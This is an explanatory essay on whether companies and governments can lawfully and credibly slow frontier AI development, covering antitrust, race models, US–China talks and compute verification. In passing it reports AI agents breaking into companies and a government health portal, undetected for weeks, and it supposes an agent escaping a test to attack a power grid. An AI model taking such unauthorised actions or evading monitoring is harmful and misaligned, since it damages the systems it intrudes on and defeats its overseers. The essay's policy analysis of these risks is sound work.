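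Embedded evaluators fit this theory quite well. Anthropic promised to admit them, OpenAI followed, and within weeks six companies had endorsed some form of outside evaluation. But evaluators cost a frontier developer very little compared with computing power, and they don't stop it from releasing anything. If a company slows down, its rivals have time to catch up, so they gain more by continuing than by slowing down too.

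### May competitors agree to slow down?

Rivals could solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, such as agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

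Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and the others would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once the danger was under control. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

| Version | Legal risk | Likely effect |
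|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak |
| Companies agree to pause together | High | Strong if they keep the agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pause | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product | Strong if the auditor is reliable |
| The law requires a pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Strong if the government enforces it |

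Companies that wanted an agreement to last would write down when a pause starts, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. Those provisions would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed. Arguing that the agreement was for safety might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

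The contrary view is that courts would not treat a safety pause like an ordinary cartel. A cartel restricts output so that its members can charge more, whereas a safety pause would cover only models with dangerous capabilities and end once developers had dealt with them. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason even to limits on televised college football, because teams cannot offer a league without agreeing on some rules, though it still struck the limits down. Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about AI, since the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people who had never bought the product.

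Competitors can also write safety standards together. In 1988 the Supreme Court recognised that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedures stop self-interested members from biasing them. That reasoning favours a standards body like the one Hassabis wants over a direct agreement on speed. A rule against releasing models that help users make biological weapons is a safety standard, even if companies need months to meet it, whereas a rule against increasing training compute by more than half in a year looks much more like a limit on output.

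No court has ruled on a pause in AI development, so both views are guesses about what judges would do. Even a small chance of losing would worry a company's lawyers, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If customers proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. A friendly federal administration could not protect the companies completely, because state attorneys general and private customers can also sue.

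The federal government could remove much of this risk. The Justice Department and the FTC are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests they explain when a pause would get the more lenient treatment. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements for national defence, which give participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used it during the pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. A law requiring everyone to pause at a set level of danger would be the safest solution, though Felstead considers it the least likely in the near term.

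Antitrust law allows the companies to ask for such a law together, because the courts protect joint lobbying even when the law sought would reduce competition. The companies would not need a general antitrust exemption, which could let them fix prices or shut out newcomers under the pretext of safety.

### When companies ask for limits and the government refuses

In September 2026, several leading developers asked for limits and the President refused. His administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so it is willing to stop a particular model, but it leaves the pace of the whole industry to the companies.

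Unless the companies agree on a pace, each will keep setting its own while watching the others. An agreement might make AI safer, but it would let six companies decide, against the wishes of an elected President, how quickly the world gets a technology that might cure diseases or cause disasters. Patients waiting for a treatment could not vote those companies out. This is another reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement, as Amodei does.

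Despite Trump's refusal, each company can still make a binding commitment on its own. California can already fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. A company could state in its framework the exact test result at which it would stop training, and give its embedded evaluators the right to tell the state if it continued. This would require no agreement with a rival, so there would be little antitrust problem. The fine would be small, and the company could still weaken the framework later, but not in secret.

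## Whether governments can coordinate across borders

A company that slows down alone can lose customers to rivals, and a country that slows its whole industry alone can lose its lead. Governments could avoid this by coordinating, with each changing its own rules or conduct because the others have agreed to change theirs. They don't need a treaty for this, but each needs a way to tell whether the others are keeping the agreement.

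Shared principles require little of governments, fifty of which can declare that people must stay in control of AI without changing what they do. One leading power can achieve more, but it does so without other governments' agreement. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its Fable model in June 2026, users in Paris and Nairobi also lost access, although no other government had agreed to this.

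### Two countries deciding how fast to go

Suppose two countries each choose either to pace AI development, taking enough time to make every model safe, or to race. The table shows both countries' scores for each outcome, with country A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does best if both pace. But a country that paces while the other races gets nothing, so its choice depends on *p*, the chance it thinks there is that the other will pace. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Two governments that both want to pace could therefore end up racing if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to pace.

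If the lone racer's score rises from 3 to 5, because winning the race brings military dominance or enormous profits, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. That is more than 4*p* for any value of *p*, so racing is the better choice even for a government that is certain the other will pace. Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

Much therefore depends on what governments believe about winning. President Trump describes AI as a race with one winner, which implies a score of 5 or more. Someone who thinks that a country racing alone could lose control of its own models, and that a country a few months behind would still get most of the benefits, would choose a score closer to 3. This year's break-ins by AI agents are some evidence for the lower score, since American agents broke into an American company.

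Verification means checking that the other country is keeping an agreement. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough to start racing too, so that both get 2. In the first game, this lowers the confidence a country needs in the other to prefer pacing from two-thirds to 40%. In the second, it lowers the average reward for racing against a country that paces from 5 to 3.5, so a country needs two-thirds confidence to prefer pacing. Even inspections that miss half of all cheating could make an agreement possible where none was before, but only if they catch the other half quickly.

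### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winning team's safety level.

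A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by 0.3. The team behind can win by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. With an enmity of 1, it will always do so if it can, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the team behind is less willing to risk disaster. The leader can then stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6, which is its lead divided by the enmity, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

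A larger lead lets the leader be more careful, which is an argument for restricting a rival's chips. But restrictions may also increase hostility. Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams can also raise the danger, and that better information about who is ahead can too, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country is keeping to the agreed limits and reveal as little as possible about how capable its models are.

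The model assumes that there is one winner and one decision and that the teams cannot negotiate. It describes the obstacles to coordination well, but it cannot predict whether governments will overcome them.

### What the US government has refused

According to TRT World, 58 countries endorsed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American objection was broader, and Vice President J.D. Vance used his speech at the summit to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity, as Kratsios (2026) recalled with approval in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

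"We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and leader of the American delegation, told the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He offered other countries American chips, cloud services and models for building their own systems. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that the United States may support voluntary cooperation.

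At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. That same week, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the United States and China for a dialogue like the one between the Cold War superpowers. The Security Council discussed AI the day after Trump's speech, and its guests included the head of Hugging Face. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the French organisers had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

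The consistent part of this policy is opposition to a world body with authority over American companies. The policy allows nonbinding statements and bilateral deals. It also promotes a form of American leadership, since countries that rely on American models depend on American decisions about them.

### Did Trump and Xi agree on anything?

Reports of Trump's meeting with China's President, Xi Jinping, on 24 September seem to conflict. The Indian Express reported that the two leaders "did not agree on safety protocols", but a White House fact sheet published late the next day, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists agreements on AI. According to the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence",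 Trump's term for AI, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

Both accounts are accurate. A safety protocol would commit each country to precautions, such as testing a model or isolating it from the internet. An incident channel, or hotline, lets officials tell each other about an accident after it happens. The CBS News headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) does not make this difference clear. The leaders had only agreed to create the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gave a speech about it on 10 November but did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

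A hotline can still prevent a disaster. If an American agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take it for an act of war unless someone told them quickly that it was a mistake. But American officials would first have to know about the escape, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Chinese officials would also have to answer the call, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

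The hotline does little to change the game, because neither country can use it to find out whether the other is racing. The dialogue might do more. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump told the other leaders there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Back in Washington on the 20th, he said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that a human should be involved in launching any major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi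 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To hold a first official dialogue on AI | Any commitment; the talks lapsed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons | A way to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start new talks on AI | An agenda |
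| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | A date for opening the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations; "joint guardrails" | A written text, definitions and a way to check |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have not said which operations count as major or how much a person has to do. Without those definitions, an officer who approves a hundred computer-chosen targets in a minute is arguably "involved".

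The earlier talks show how fragile such arrangements are. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the delegations were mismatched, with American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats and political officials. A treaty would last longer than a personal understanding, but it needs 67 votes in the Senate, 11 more than the Democrats have in their new majority.

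In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss slowing AI development together. Nothing they have announced so far covers the pace of development, and some Chinese specialists would not expect it to. One, quoted in the aisafetychina newsletter's *China US launch AI dialogue*, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow cooperation, such as joint exercises in which officials practise responding to an AI accident. By that modest standard, the autumn's meetings were a reasonable start.

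### What China wants

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2025. TRT World describes a plan based on equal access to AI, more cross-border collaboration, and fewer restrictions on hardware and the movement of skilled people. Xi Jinping argued in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI. At the Shenzhen meeting, he also called for coordinating with the United States on safety and keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

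These proposals suit China's interests. A global body that promoted equal access would pressure the United States to sell China better chips. Poorer countries also have reason to support the idea, since they cannot train frontier models and do not want to depend on two or three American companies. But wider access and safer development are different goals, and an organisation could promote access for years without limiting any models.

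China has been no more willing than the United States to slow AI development. It did not join the 22 leaders who called in September for more control over frontier AI. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reports that both governments have rejected calls to slow AI for safety. This is weak evidence of China's position, and Xi has spoken more favorably of restraint than Trump has. But China is behind in chips, so Chinese officials could see an agreement to hold everyone at the present level as an agreement to stay behind.

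This is a problem for the last step of Amodei's plan, in which the United States would pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In the game, the controls reduce what China gets if both countries pace. The United States could also use them in a negotiation by offering to relax them in return for inspections. Instead, the administration is tightening them, and Bessent has said that American laboratories' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That description would make it hard to offer China chips.

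### Governments that are not waiting

Other countries have built some institutions without American leadership. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which described the "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers, published a shorter brief on loss of control on 21 September. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* that the panel concluded from the Hugging Face breach that the traditional approach to safety was failing. The panel did not predict a catastrophe, but it recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power: limiting the tools an agent can use, recording and monitoring what it does, and being able to cut it off.

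Government testing offices also work together. Ten of them, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024; China is not a member. Members have jointly tested the same models, partly to learn how much differences in method change the results. The network dropped "safety" from its name at the end of 2025 but still works on measurement. Britain's institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI, so the network depends less on American money than one might expect.

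On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement signed by 22 leaders. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing by qualified evaluators, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Hindustan Times notes that the leaders do not specify that level.

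| Body or proposal | What it does | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses the evidence | Nothing |
| UN dialogue on AI | Brings governments together once a year | Nothing |
| Network of testing institutes | Compares and improves tests | Nothing; each institute has only its own country's powers |
| The 22 leaders' call | Asks for testing, standards and a new institution | Nothing; signatories can pass laws at home |
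| A jointly owned frontier model | Would reduce dependence on foreign companies | Only its own developers |

The first four could all help with coordination. Governments cannot agree to stop at a dangerous capability unless they agree on how to measure it, and the testing institutes are working on that. With a shared archive of incidents, every country would have learned in July what the Hugging Face breach looked like from the inside. But none of these bodies can force a company to hand over a document.

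Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but they can enter a country only with its government's consent. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency built the same way could embarrass either country by reporting its violations but would have no power to stop them.

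The most ambitious proposal is for medium-sized economies to build their own frontier model together. A memo published by Uppsala University (2026) argues that these countries must otherwise depend on foreign AI, or restrict its use and fall behind. These "bridge powers" would pool computing power, energy, researchers and data. The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and others published a blueprint for this in November 2025, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Having a good model of their own would make it easier for these governments to ban a dangerous American one. But it would also add another team to the race, which in Armstrong's model can make a disaster more likely. The partners could reduce that risk by committing from the start to stay slightly behind the frontier.

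These countries also have more power than their statements suggest. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, using mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the leaders of both countries signed the call. The two governments could in principle block supplies to any chipmaker whose customers would not accept inspections. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in where they go, and few European leaders would start a dispute with Washington over this while they rely on American troops.

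### Does the United States have to lead?

On the day 22 leaders called for global AI safeguards, OpenAI urged the US government to lead the development of global standards, warning that a fragmented system would otherwise form around it (Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*). The best precedent for this is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

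Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, resisted further limits and stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when more regulation seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont announced its support for international limits the following year. It expected stricter American rules anyway, and these would hurt it less if its foreign competitors faced limits too. It also had a good chance of selling the replacements.

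The Reagan administration was divided over the Montreal Protocol. Some officials opposed any treaty, and the Interior Secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan overruled them. American negotiators then pressed a reluctant European Community to agree to halve CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the phase-out. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

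AI is similar in that some leading American companies now want rules that would also cover their rivals. In 1987 the administration was divided, but the United States still led because the President made a decision. Trump could do the same, and his announcement of joint guardrails suggests that he is less firmly opposed than he sounds in his speeches.

But the ozone treaty was an easier bargain. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites a government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits to Americans would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted. In terms of the two-country game, the United States did best by cutting CFCs regardless of what other countries did, so it didn't need to trust them. Few people in Washington think the United States would do best by slowing down AI regardless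 of what other countries do.

CFCs also had substitutes that kept food just as cold, whereas a weaker AI model cannot do everything a stronger one can. CFCs had little military value. And scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. Other researchers traced the rise largely to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

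The history of the Montreal Protocol does not show that the United States has to act first. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans in 1983, and the United States took up much of the cause afterwards. The treaty did need American participation, though, because a large part of the CFC industry was in the United States.

In 1997, Canada led negotiations for a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without the United States, China or Russia. More than 160 countries joined and members destroyed tens of millions of mines, so middle powers can change one another's conduct. But the treaty did not bind the United States, China or Russia, and Finland left it in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. An agreement on AI without the United States and China could settle how its members test, buy and use models. It could not limit how fast the most capable models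 improve, because almost all the companies that train them are in those two countries.

### Models that cross borders by themselves

China's participation also affects how well rules work inside the United States. American companies now widely use open-weight Chinese models. If Congress required safety tests before release, a Chinese developer with no American office could still publish an untested model on a foreign website, and American programmers could download it within hours.

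Congress could still forbid businesses to use untested models, or forbid cloud companies to host them. Most large companies would probably obey, but such a rule would not stop criminals, the people it would most need to stop. The order against Fable had a similar gap, since it left everyone free to use the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Chinese models limit how long the United States could usefully slow down alone. If Chinese developers are six months behind, a nine-month American pause would use up the lead, and the most capable models would then come from companies that had not agreed to any restrictions. The pause would also slow the Chinese companies somewhat, because they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

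This supports making a deal as much as it supports racing. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing a dangerous model far more easily than the American government could stop people from downloading it. It has reason to, because criminals could use the model against Chinese hospitals and banks too. A narrow agreement to bar the open release of models that can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon would do little to weaken either country in ordinary competition. According to Brookings, how to treat open models is still one of the unsettled questions for the talks. Open models also make verification easier, since any government can download and test them without asking the developer.

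### Checking that the other side has slowed down

TRT World calls the verification problem "insurmountable" because nuclear warheads and missiles are large and easy to count, while developers can train a model in secret and copy it anywhere. It is right about copying, but training a frontier model is much harder to hide.

An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a realistic 40% of its top speed. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would therefore take about 2.9 million days on one chip, or about 96 days on 30,000. Those 30,000 chips and their cooling would draw about 40 megawatts, more than 30,000 American homes use. Satellites can see a building with that much cooling equipment, and electricity companies and customs officials have records of what goes into it. With only 3,000 chips, the same training would take more than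 two and a half years.

Inspectors could easily miss a secret project inside a large legal industry. If China received all of the nearly 880,000 chips that American officials had approved for sale by May, a secret project could train this model in three months with about 3.4% of them. Inspectors therefore have to know what almost every large group of chips is doing, which is harder than finding the data centres.

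Several researchers have proposed ways for governments to verify how AI models are trained. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the run the developer had declared. The scheme also requires governments to track who owns each advanced chip, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

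*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, compares ten methods. Five need no permission from the country under suspicion: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three depend on access to data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The other two use the chips themselves to report their location or activity. The first five are available soonest, but they are better at finding a data centre than at revealing what happens inside it.

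*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. Independent layers help because a cheat has to defeat every one. If three such layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 78% chance, well above the 50% in the earlier example. The real chance could be lower, because a government skilled enough to fool one layer might well be able to fool another.

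Baker and colleagues concluded that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices needed to do so. Chip makers would need time to add new security features, and hundreds of thousands of older chips would stay in use. Countries would not trust monitoring equipment made by the other side, so they would have to design it jointly or let each side take apart random samples.

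Governments would also have to keep lowering any limit on computing power as developers learned to get more from each chip. Enforcing the limit would not show how much of a company's research its own models are doing, which worries Amodei most. To measure that, inspectors would need the kind of access to staff and records that an embedded evaluator has. The US government does not yet require its own companies to give anyone such access, so it is unlikely to grant it to Chinese inspectors.

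Governments, however, can develop the equipment without waiting for a treaty. Britain, Canada or Japan could pay engineers to build monitoring devices, install them in a data centre at home and invite American and Chinese experts to try to evade them.
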